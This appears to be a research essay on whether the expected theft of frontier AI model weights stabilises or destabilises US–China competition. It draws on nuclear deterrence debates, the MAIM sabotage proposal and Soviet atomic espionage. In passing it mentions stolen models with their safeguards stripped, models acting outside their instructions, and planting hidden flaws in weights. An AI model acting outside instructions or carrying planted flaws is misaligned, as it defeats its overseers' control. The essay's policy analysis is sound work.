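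A similar argument applies to countries. If China depended heavily on copying American models, an American pause would slow China too. That would weaken the American Enterprise Institute's argument that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it alone stopped developing superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* recounts this argument, in which the think tank cited a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion in AI.

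The models don't capture this because a team's capability in them doesn't depend on what its rival builds. Suppose a thief is two months behind the leader and does its own research at half the leader's speed. If the leader pauses, the thief needs four months to catch up. At a fifth of the leader's speed, the ratio tlevin assumed for country Y, it would need ten. A thief that could only copy would never catch up. Theft still shortens the possible pause, since a rival that was nine months behind without theft would need 18 months at half speed. But the length of a safe pause depends on both the gap and the rival's own research.

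Repeated theft can also weaken the leader's reason to move fast. If a rival will copy every improvement within two months, finishing one a month earlier does not give the leader more time alone with it. The leader may still want to finish earlier for commercial reasons, or because it hopes to do something decisive in those two months.

Armstrong and colleagues also count only the winner's safety level, as if the loser never ran an AI of its own. After a theft, two AIs may be in use, and either could cause a disaster. Suppose the leader's AI has a 90% chance of being safe, while the thief's copy, with its safeguards removed, has a 70% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 63%. If the leader made its own AI perfectly safe, that chance would rise by seven percentage points, instead of the ten it would gain without theft. A leader that expects a careless thief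 therefore gets less protection from its own caution and has less reason to give up speed for it.

But the two risks are partly linked, because the thief's AI starts as a copy of the leader's. If the leader has trained its model to have safer goals, the copy will have them too unless the thief trains them away. Monitoring systems, access controls and experienced staff stay with the leader, so a leader that expects theft has a reason to put more of its effort into building safety into the weights in ways that are hard to remove. This could also make the stolen copy less dangerous.

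## Whether the spread of a dangerous capability makes states cautious

Expected theft would be less worrying if great powers became more careful with a dangerous technology once their rivals had it too. Political scientists have argued for more than 40 years about whether this happens with nuclear weapons. Their argument applies to a stolen AI model only if the model resembles a nuclear weapon in the ways that matter for deterrence.

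### Waltz and Sagan

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the spread of these weapons makes states more cautious. A government that starts a conventional war can hope to win and expects only limited suffering if it loses, but one that attacks a nuclear power risks losing everything, and it can see this without a careful estimate. It also doesn't have to be sure that its victim would retaliate. If it would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation, any chance of retaliation above 1% should deter it.

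Waltz thought a small arsenal could create that much doubt. In 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not promise to destroy them all. A country with ten real warheads and ten dummies could leave an attacker equally unsure. Waltz also expected arms races to slow, because a state that can already inflict unbearable damage gains nothing from more warheads.

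Scott Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, that Waltz had described what rational states would do, but that the weapons are run by military organisations with their own habits and interests. Sagan argued that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war, partly because they tend to think war is coming anyway and leave its aftermath to politicians. Some senior American officers still favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1954, four years after President Truman had publicly rejected it.

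Sagan also denied that states automatically build forces that can survive an attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s. Technical problems and political turmoil explain part of the delay, but the officers in charge of the missiles also kept asking for more and did little to protect the ones they had. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages about its missile submarines through a seabed cable and put up a beach sign telling fishermen not to anchor there. An American submarine crew found the cable and tapped it.

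Sagan also worried about accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the American air-defence command received a false report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. During the same crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without higher approval, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors.

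Waltz's supporters can answer that none of these episodes led to nuclear war. But Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls his debate with Sagan an unfair fight, because a single nuclear war would be enough to prove Waltz wrong. A long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nuclear rivals ran a 1% risk of nuclear war every year, they would still have about a 61% chance of getting through 50 years without one.

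### Studies of nuclear-armed states

Statistical studies have not settled the dispute. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) found that two nuclear powers were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Earlier work had suggested that they were 2.7 million times less likely. An estimate that large usually means that the data contain too few relevant wars to put much limit on the size of the estimated effect.

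The same shortage of cases weakens Bell and Miller's result. There are few pairs of nuclear powers, and most pairs of states never fight, so a test could easily miss a real effect. In a post for the LSE (2013), Bell and Miller wrote that they thought the spread of nuclear weapons was neither as dangerous nor as stabilizing as others had claimed, and that the weapons might still deter wars of conquest.

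In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, Suh (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence and found more support for caution. Bell and Miller had also reported that nuclear-armed states were more likely to start military confrontations. Suh argued that this finding depended on including every pair of states in the world, and on a method that made questionable assumptions about how comparable those pairs were. When Suh accounted for differences between pairs in other ways, the emboldening effect became much less reliable, but a deterrent effect remained.

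A state seeking nuclear weapons may be in most danger before it gets them. Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom*, compared nuclear weapons programmes with the outbreak of armed conflicts from 1945 to 2001. They found that the closer a state came to getting the weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk dropped sharply, though not below the risk for states that had not sought them. That comparison may understate how much the weapons protect a state, since states with dangerous enemies are the most likely to want them.

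This danger could take a different form with stolen AI. Theft can be so quick that the leader has little time to attack while it is under way. But a state crosses the nuclear threshold only once, whereas a stolen model starts going out of date immediately. Each new model the leader builds puts the thief behind again, so the thief might go through the dangerous period repeatedly without reaching the safer one that follows.

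Waltz favoured only the gradual spread of nuclear weapons. He thought states needed time to learn what the weapons could do and how having them limited a state's behaviour, and he warned that rapid change might be destabilizing. Theft can give a government a capability suddenly, so even his argument gives limited support to the claim that the theft of model weights would make states cautious.

### Whether a stolen model can deter

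Waltz's case for nuclear weapons rests on four conditions:

- **Survival:** a state can still retaliate after an attack.
- **Certain damage:** nobody doubts that retaliation would be terrible.
- **Known ownership:** states know who has the weapon and who has used it.
- **Reliable control:** nobody uses the weapon by accident or without permission.

A stolen model only partly meets the survival condition. Copies of the weights would probably survive an attack, but the chips needed to run them might not. The thief must also be able to hurt the leader after being attacked. If it planned to break into the leader's networks, the leader could use the original model to find and repair the flaws the thief would exploit.

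Waltz pointed out that one side's better nuclear missiles do not make the other side's obsolete, because missiles do not have to fight each other. Battleships did have to fight each other, so older ones lost much of their value when Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, with its longer-range guns, in 1906. A model that attacks networks is more like a battleship, because it may have to get past a newer model that defends them.

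Having many ways to retaliate may not help much either. If each of ten hidden warheads has an independent 10% chance of surviving an attack and reaching a city, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But ten planned network attacks, each with the same 10% chance of working, might all rely on flaws that a single round of repairs would fix. The chance that at least one works would then stay near 10%. The survival condition therefore probably fails if the leader's newer models are good at defence, but nobody yet knows how good they will be.

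AI does not yet meet the condition of certain damage. A planner who cannot tell whether nuclear retaliation would destroy two cities or ten still knows not to attack. But a network attack might cut off a country's electricity for an afternoon or for months, and no government has seen what the most capable models could do in a war. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and listed disagreement about AI's risks as one difference between the two technologies. One of these works argues that the superpowers could agree on the 1968 treaty against nuclear proliferation only once each was vulnerable to the other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable.

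In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of doubt about what rivals' AI can do is more dangerous than the arrival of AGI. A state that stole a model's weights could reduce its own doubt by testing its copy, but the leading state still would not know how well the thief could use it.

Expecting theft could matter most by changing what states believe their rivals have. Nuclear deterrence can work even when ownership is in doubt. Waltz noted that Egypt could not know whether Israel had no warheads, ten or 20, and he thought such doubt was enough to make an attacker hesitate. Similarly, a state leading in AI that assumed its rival had a stolen model might treat that rival carefully even if no theft had happened.

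But uncertain retaliation deters only if the possible damage is very large. Suppose the leader would again gain 10 by attacking, but would lose only 20 if its rival retaliated with a stolen model. The chance of retaliation would then have to be above 50% to deter it. If the leader thought there was an 80% chance that its rival had the model, and a 60% chance that retaliation would work if so, it would put the overall chance at 48% and attack. If it stood to lose 1,000, the same 48% chance would deter it.

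States also have to know who attacked them. Waltz thought no government would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, because it could not be sure of staying anonymous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert, which would undermine threats of punishment. Theft could make attackers even harder to identify, since an attack with a stolen model might look like the work of the original owner or another thief. This part of the condition fails for many of the attacks that a stolen model would make easier.

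No one knows whether a thief could reliably control its copy of a model. The United States and China have guarded nuclear weapons for decades, and either could keep a model on a network with no outside connections. But warheads sit unused, while a government would want many people to use a model every day for many tasks. The model might also act outside its instructions, and the thief would not have the staff who know its faults. If organisations tend to hide their mistakes, as Sagan argued, a secret programme built on a stolen model would have even more reason to do so.

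Waltz also required that a state not have to fire its weapons early, in response to what might be a false alarm, to keep them from being destroyed. A thief might also have to act early. If it expected the leader's next round of repairs to cut off its access to the leader's networks, it would have to use that access soon or lose it.

### What nuclear arsenals already deter

The United States and China do not need AI to deter each other from a major war, because their nuclear weapons meet Waltz's conditions much better than a stolen model does. If Fearon is right that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, this will stay true whichever country has the best model. Theft would then add little to deterrence between them. This assessment would change if stolen models also spread to weaker states or non-state groups, because some have no nuclear arsenal and others have no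 territory that a victim could threaten in return.

Nuclear deterrence is much weaker in smaller conflicts. Waltz accepted that states can fight without fear of escalation where little is at stake. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they left out indirect conflict, in which states avoid fighting each other openly. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly.

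One possible explanation is the stability–instability paradox, the idea that states take more risks in small conflicts when they feel safe from a nuclear war. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) tested it on three pairs of states: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They combined data from other pairs to estimate how much conflict each pair would have had without nuclear weapons, and found only limited support for the paradox. The evidence that nuclear weapons cause smaller conflicts is therefore mixed, but the weapons clearly don't prevent all such conflicts. Hacking and sabotage with a stolen model could often be too minor for a nuclear threat to be believable.

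AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence by making one side's weapons look vulnerable, which could make governments more cautious about conventional war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because neither side wants to start a fight that could turn nuclear. If a stolen model seemed to threaten nuclear command systems, both governments might be more reluctant to fight over Taiwan. But if they did fight, each would have more reason to use its nuclear weapons early.

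## Sabotage threats, first strikes and arms racing

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed the idea, think great powers are already close to this situation, because each would try to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate the rest. They hope that clear rules can limit any sabotage, and that the threat alone will usually be enough to deter rivals.

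### How MAIM is supposed to work

A bid for AI dominance would trigger the sabotage. Rivals would fear such a bid because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja name a more specific trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves rather than only assisting people with it, as they do now.

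A state would start with the mildest measures and climb only if its rival kept going:

1. It spies on the project to learn what the rival is building.
2. It sabotages the project covertly, for example by degrading a training run.
3. It openly attacks data centres, or their power and cooling, through computer networks.
4. It attacks data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

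Each step would also be a warning to the rival that worse might follow. To keep the regime stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection. An AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. This would give a government some of the reassurance Habryka hoped it could get from theft, without giving it the rival's model.

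Hendrycks and Khoja think states can already carry out such sabotage. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, the supply of advanced chips is fragile, and most laboratories have poor security.

### What MAIM implies about stolen weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weights away from terrorists, whom states cannot reliably deter, but think it implausible that security could stop a superpower. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post introducing the paper, Hendrycks recommends aiming for SL3 or SL4, which he describes as security against insiders and non-state attackers. He grants that SL5 would have benefits but considers it "arguably much less crucial".

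That is a judgment about priorities. Hendrycks and colleagues don't argue that superpowers should steal each other's models, and SL4 on RAND's scale would stop most of a leading state's standard operations. But MAIM benefits from weak security because it gives saboteurs a way in. Hendrycks and colleagues put weight theft on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert sabotage, and they seem to regard theft between superpowers as part of the contest that MAIM would regulate.

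It may be hard to let a rival steal a model while keeping it from terrorists. Suppose terrorists have a 5% chance each year of stealing the model from the leader. If a rival also has a copy and guards it less well, giving terrorists a 10% chance of stealing it there, their overall chance rises to 14.5%.

### Whether the threats would deter anyone

The most prominent early criticism was *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). They doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. In their view, each side would watch the other almost paranoically, which could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

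A reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* had a similar doubt about hacking, arguing that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks and that the leading companies have dozens of data-centre sites. A saboteur might do better by targeting one crucial training run than by trying to stop a whole industry.

Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so a 20% chance that the sabotage would fail is enough reason to carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that carries on. The state would have to protect its project with money it could have spent on research, and threats aimed at an intelligence recursion might push it towards less risky methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how determined it was.

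They add that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. They blame the race to superintelligence itself for both poor visibility and the danger of mistaken attacks, but critics can still ask whether openly planning for sabotage would increase that danger.

Delaney divided the argument into three claims and estimated how likely each was if the ones before it were true:

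- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down to avoid a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. The estimates are personal judgments, but they help show where theft matters.

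### Copying instead of destroying

Delaney doubts the second claim partly because repeated theft might keep the United States from ever gaining a large lead. If that prospect halved the chance of Chinese sabotage, from 60% to 30%, his overall estimate would fall from about 25% to 13%.

A country that is behind may also gain more time from theft than from sabotage. By the earlier estimate, China is about nine months behind America's best models. If it stole the newest model and had it running at scale two months later, it would gain seven months. If each cyberattack stopped American development for two weeks, China would need about 15 attacks to gain as much.

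A state that relies on stolen models also has a reason not to sabotage the leader's next training run, since that would destroy the model it hoped to steal. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim to have done so, to stop the United States from trusting them with military work. A thief that planted real flaws would have to copy the model first or know how to repair it.

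But having a copy addresses only one of the fears behind MAIM. A government worried that its rival would lose control of an AI would still want to stop the project.

A stolen copy would also soon become much less useful during an intelligence recursion, which is when MAIM's supporters most want states to act. Expecting theft might therefore prevent early, minor sabotage but leave states with the same reasons for a desperate attack later.

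If theft made sabotage unnecessary, it would also relieve the pressure on the leader to slow down. Supporters of MAIM want to keep that pressure, so they would not count every attack avoided this way as a success.

### When better security removes a safer option

If American laboratories reached SL5, China would probably lose the ability to copy weights and find it harder to watch American projects or disrupt them by hacking. It would then have to choose between accepting America's lead and using force. Delaney therefore suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. With weaker security, rivals could see more and hack more effectively, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles.

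A defence against theft doesn't always prevent sabotage. The priorities in Gekker and colleagues' agenda include hardware that protects weights while chips use them, and a tamper-resistant module to guard them. Neither would protect a data centre's electricity supply. Spare data centres would help a leader recover from sabotage but wouldn't make its weights harder to steal.

| | Project is easy to sabotage | Project is hard to sabotage |
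|---|---|---|
| **Weights are easy to steal** | The laggard can copy the model or disrupt the project | The laggard can keep up, but cannot stop a project it thinks is unsafe |
| **Weights are hard to steal** | The laggard can disrupt the project, but must build its own models | The laggard must accept the lead or use force |

The bottom-right case is the most dangerous if the laggard fears domination. MAIM could still work in the bottom-left case, so protecting weights would not necessarily undermine it. But rivals would have to see enough of each other's projects to know when to act, and Arnold doubted in his essay for AI Frontiers that they could.

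Leaving a project open to sabotage is risky because more than one rival may take advantage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, since it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can deter a project even if nobody knows who would sabotage it. But a government whose data centre has failed still has to decide whom to blame, and the United States might retaliate against China for an attack by Russia.

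### When the leader discovers a theft

A successful theft might reassure the thief, but the leader, on discovering it, could treat it as an attack. Gekker and colleagues, whose July 2026 agenda ranked deterring theft and sabotage first, want clear government policies that signal a credible commitment to defend AI assets. Some of them work for companies that could profit from the agenda's other recommendations, but the examples they disclose do not include a deterrence strategy.

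Suppose a theft is worth 10 to the thief. The leader notices half of all thefts, correctly identifies the thief in 60% of those cases, and punishes the thief in half of the cases where it has made a correct identification. The thief faces only a 15% chance of punishment, so the penalty must be about 67 to deter it. If a declared policy led the leader to punish every thief it identified, the chance would double to 30%, and a penalty of 34 would be enough. A smaller penalty is probably less likely to start a war.

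A government that has publicly promised to punish theft will find it harder to leave a theft unpunished. It may feel obliged to respond even if the stolen model was of little use, or if the thief could now hit back much harder. It would therefore do better to threaten a punishment it would want to carry out. Cutting off a thief's access to rented chips, for example, would punish the thief and limit its use of the stolen model.

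A policy against both theft and sabotage would also conflict with MAIM, which requires states to be willing to sabotage. Delaney recommends credibly threatening severe retaliation for sabotage, but only to people who prefer an American race to MAIM. The United States could in principle punish theft while tolerating limited sabotage of a dangerous project, but it is hard to imagine a president announcing such a policy.

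The leader may also be unable to tell theft from sabotage in time. An intruder in a laboratory's network might be there to copy the weights, corrupt them or just look around. If the leader waited to find out which, it might be too late to prevent any damage.

### Whether stolen models reward striking first

A Lawfare essay argues that new weapons usually give a state only a temporary advantage, because other countries soon acquire them, and that AI will spread even faster. On this view, a temporary lead brings little reward, which is a reason not to fight over one. But a state that already expects a war has a reason to use its advantage before it disappears.

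Suppose a state that has stolen a model would lose 100 in a war, or 50 if it first disabled its enemy's command networks. The model gives it a 60% chance of disabling them today, but trying would certainly start the war, so its average loss from striking now is 70. If it waits, there may be no war. The table shows how likely the state must think war is before it prefers to strike now.

| What would happen if the thief waited and war came | Average loss in the war | Chance of war needed to make striking now better |
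|---|---|---|
| The thief strikes first, and its attack works as well as today | 70 | No chance is high enough |
| The thief strikes first, but repairs have cut its chance of success to 30% | 85 | 82% |
| The enemy strikes first and disables the thief's networks | 120 | 58% |
| The enemy strikes first, but the thief has repaired its networks | 80 | 88% |

In this example, the model's short useful life is a reason to attack only if war already seems very likely. Fear of the enemy's first strike is a stronger reason, though it is much weaker if the thief has repaired its own networks.

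Theft could also push both sides to deploy AI early. The thief may not want to spend months testing a copy that will soon be out of date, and the leader may not want to test its own model while the thief's copy is already in use. If either state relied on an untested model to detect attacks, it might respond to a false alarm. The thief might still hesitate to give its copy control of weapons, since a leader that expected theft could have planted flaws in the weights.

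*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of *Two Moonshots*, an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants played senior American officials advising the president on an AI crisis. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said that it had reached AGI and asked the government for help.

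Participants' beliefs about the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who thought AGI would give such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

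This gives some support to the stabilizing case. If officials expected a rival to copy AGI soon after it appeared, they might see less reason to take risks to get it first. But the crisis in the exercise was not about theft, so the results don't show whether expecting theft would have this effect. They also don't show how Chinese officials would respond.

### Building up in peacetime

Even if neither government plans to strike first, both may build up their forces, and MAIM would not prevent this. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want the United States to adopt AI-enabled weapons, carefully bring AI into military command and make more of its advanced chips at home. MAIM also gives states a reason to prepare attacks on each other's data centres and pay for defences against such attacks.

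Expected theft could push spending towards things that spies cannot copy. Suppose the leading country gains 1.5 units of military advantage per billion dollars spent on AI research and one unit per billion spent on drones. If a rival's theft removes half the advantage from research, each billion spent on it yields only 0.75 units, so drones become the better purchase. A rival that steals its models instead of developing them also has more money left for drones. Theft might therefore slow the race to build better models but speed up the race to build weapons that use them.

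Closer ties between laboratories and the military could also make theft more serious. Predd and colleagues report that participants in *Two Moonshots* often called for more investment and looser energy regulation, and considered giving laboratories access to classified data. A model trained on military secrets might reveal some of them to a thief. That would make its weights more valuable to a foreign intelligence service and give the government more reason to treat their theft as an attack on the armed forces.

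RAND's study of the decision to speed up AI development concludes that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the global risks. Theft doesn't create that understanding, although it may make losing the race less frightening.

### Resilience instead of threats

Michael Mazarr, who helped write the RAND critique of MAIM, proposes an alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to affect some fields much earlier than others. If so, there may be no single moment at which one state can dominate the rest. His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

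- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI progress and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- It makes its AI industry, infrastructure and wider society harder to disable.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, states must remain able to attack each other's projects first.

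Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience and draws on the Cold War. Its goals are to avoid disaster and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Both strategies are fairly well suited to a world where governments expect theft. A country with well-defended networks and spare data centres is safer whether its rival has stolen a model, built its own or done neither. It doesn't need a large lead to protect itself, and it has less reason to attack on suspicion.

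But Mazarr recommends some measures that supporters of MAIM fear, including hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic, and they want states to avoid defences that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

They disagree mainly about how suddenly AI could give one state an overwhelming advantage. If the advantage grows slowly, a laggard can respond by developing or stealing better models, and it has less to fear from a hardened data centre. If the advantage comes suddenly, the leader's promise of restraint may not reassure the laggard, and strong defences would remove its options short of war. Mazarr concedes that leaders who expect a sudden change might be tempted to attack, even if that expectation is wrong. So far he sees little sign that Washington or Beijing expects one. American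 officials generally assume that they can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual.

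## Atomic espionage and the end of the American monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. It lost this monopoly years sooner than it expected, partly because spies had given bomb designs to the Soviet Union. This is the closest historical parallel to a rival power stealing a frontier AI model, but the theft was hidden. American leaders expected a Soviet bomb eventually, but they learned how much the Soviets had stolen mainly after the first Soviet test. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence of how a leading country acts as it loses a monopoly than of how two governments act when both expect theft.

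### What the spies gave Moscow

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bombs, in 1944 as part of a British team. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian said that Fuchs told the Soviets how the plutonium bomb worked and why it needed an unusual design. Some plutonium atoms split by themselves, which would make a simple bomb go off too early and waste most of its power. Soviet physicists did not know this because they had no plutonium to study. Los Alamos had solved the problem with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium very quickly. The first Soviet bomb used the same design.

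Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed on the secret of implosion. He was 19, and the authorities never charged him, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a company blog. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that two historians had identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, whose role had stayed hidden for 70 years. Since the public can take that long to learn of a spy, the lack of a confirmed theft of AI weights is weak evidence that none has happened.

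Stalin was slow to use what his spies sent him. A British report showing that a bomb was possible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project a year later, and by early 1945 it had perhaps 1,000 people. According to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the first American test was near. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the Americans had bombed Hiroshima.

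Habryka hoped that spying might calm a race. Stalin had good information about the American project, but he still raced once he had seen what the bomb could do. However, Habryka was mainly concerned about states that wrongly fear they are behind. Stalin really was behind, and spying cannot reassure a government whose fears are correct.

### What a stolen design left to do

The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and build plants to extract the plutonium. In August 1945 it did not know where the uranium would come from. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply. A Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, thought the find saved a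 year on the first experimental reactor.

Holloway said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that by 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, including about 200,000 mining uranium in Eastern Europe and more than 200,000 in construction. The Soviet mines used prison labour, according to The New York Review of Books.

Secrecy also limited the value of the stolen information. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he presented them as his own suggestions and let others work them out independently. Even Beria never fully trusted the results. He had sent observers to an American test in 1946, and after the Soviet test he asked one of them whether the two explosions had looked alike. A government that steals a model can check it much more easily, by running it.

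According to MiGFlug, historians credit the spies with saving the Soviet Union one or two years. MiGFlug is a weak source for an important number, but the estimate is plausible. Holloway gives no figure in the interview, but he thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, only more slowly.

The first Soviet test came about 49 months after the first American one. On this estimate, the gap would have been 61 to 73 months without espionage, so theft removed between a fifth and a third of the American lead. On the earlier estimate, regular theft of AI models would cut China's average lag by 44%, from nine months to five. One would expect theft to have a larger effect on AI, because stolen weights are a working system for anyone with enough chips, whereas a stolen bomb design still has to be built through a huge industrial project.

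The history supports the view that theft shortens a lead without eliminating it. It also gives some support to limiting the supply of chips, since Gordin thinks the shortage of uranium significantly slowed the Soviet project. But Groves had assumed uranium was rare, and the Soviet Union found enough once it searched in earnest. China would have to manufacture advanced chips rather than mine them, but it can pursue them with the same determination.

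Hatz recounts that the philosopher Toby Ord drew a stronger conclusion from Soviet spying. Ord argued that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rivals would follow too closely to leave much time for safety work. He therefore rejected plans to delay that work until just before powerful AI arrives. The atomic case supports his claim about leaks better than his claim about close rivals, because the key ideas leaked almost immediately but the Soviet bomb took four more years. Ord's conclusion depends on whether a rival could turn stolen ideas into a working AI much faster than that. It probably could if it already had the chips and a strong AI industry.

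### Forecasts that left out the spies

American predictions of the Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never. Gordin collected many of them, including these:

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
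| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost a year before the earliest date the CIA had thought possible and nearly four years before the date it had thought probable. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the test was late by the Soviets' own schedule, coming 20 months after the date their government had set in 1946.

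Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a Soviet bomb later. Groves knew how hard the industrial work was and how little uranium the Soviets had, but he underestimated how ruthlessly Stalin would direct a ruined economy towards one goal. Some forecasters also kept saying the bomb was "five years" away as the years passed. An earlier success may have misled the Americans too. Houghton, in a doctoral dissertation, points out that American intelligence had judged Germany's wartime bomb programme correctly.

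None of the estimates explicitly allowed for espionage. Groves knew more about the spying than the other forecasters, but seems not to have considered it at all. Officials had had good reason to consider it since September 1945, when a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada and exposed a spy in the atomic project.

Expecting theft would have made the forecasts better, but probably not accurate. The CIA's probable date was about 46 months too late. If spying saved the Soviet Union 12 to 24 months, it accounts for between a quarter and a half of that error. An analyst who had known about all the spying would still have expected the bomb between mid-1951 and mid-1952. Governments judging China's AI progress face the same problem, since they can know that a rival steals without knowing how well it will use what it steals.

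The mistaken forecasts made American leaders less worried. *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, a chapter in a history of nuclear strategy, argues that the monopoly let the United States put off hard choices about its armed forces. This fits the idea that a hidden theft may keep the peace for a while.

The Soviet government had reasons both to advertise its progress on the bomb and to hide it. In November 1947, nearly two years before the first Soviet test, Foreign Minister Molotov hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret. Gordin thinks such claims were useful for deterring an American attack. After the test, the Soviets said nothing, because news of a single bomb might provoke an attack before they could build a stockpile. American instruments detected radioactive debris from the test over the Pacific, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. A government that had just stolen a model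 might stay silent for the same reason, and could probably do so for longer, since running a model does not release debris that other countries can detect.

### Why the United States did not attack

The theory of preventive war suggests that the United States had a motive to attack before its monopoly ended. But its arsenal was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948, according to declassified figures. The B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Europe in July 1948 as a warning during the Berlin crisis were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

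American planners did not expect atomic bombs alone to win a war. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that they treated the bomb as a better way to destroy factories in a long war like the one they had just fought. In May 1949, a military committee concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might unite the population behind its government. A war plan approved that December assumed that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back onto the continent. In a preventive war, America would thus have lost the countries it most wanted to protect. In Bas and Coe's terms, the monopoly did not improve America's chance of winning enough to justify the losses.

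The forecasts indicated that the Soviet bomb was probably years away, which gave officials another reason to put off a decision. This fits Bas and Coe's explanation of why America waited.

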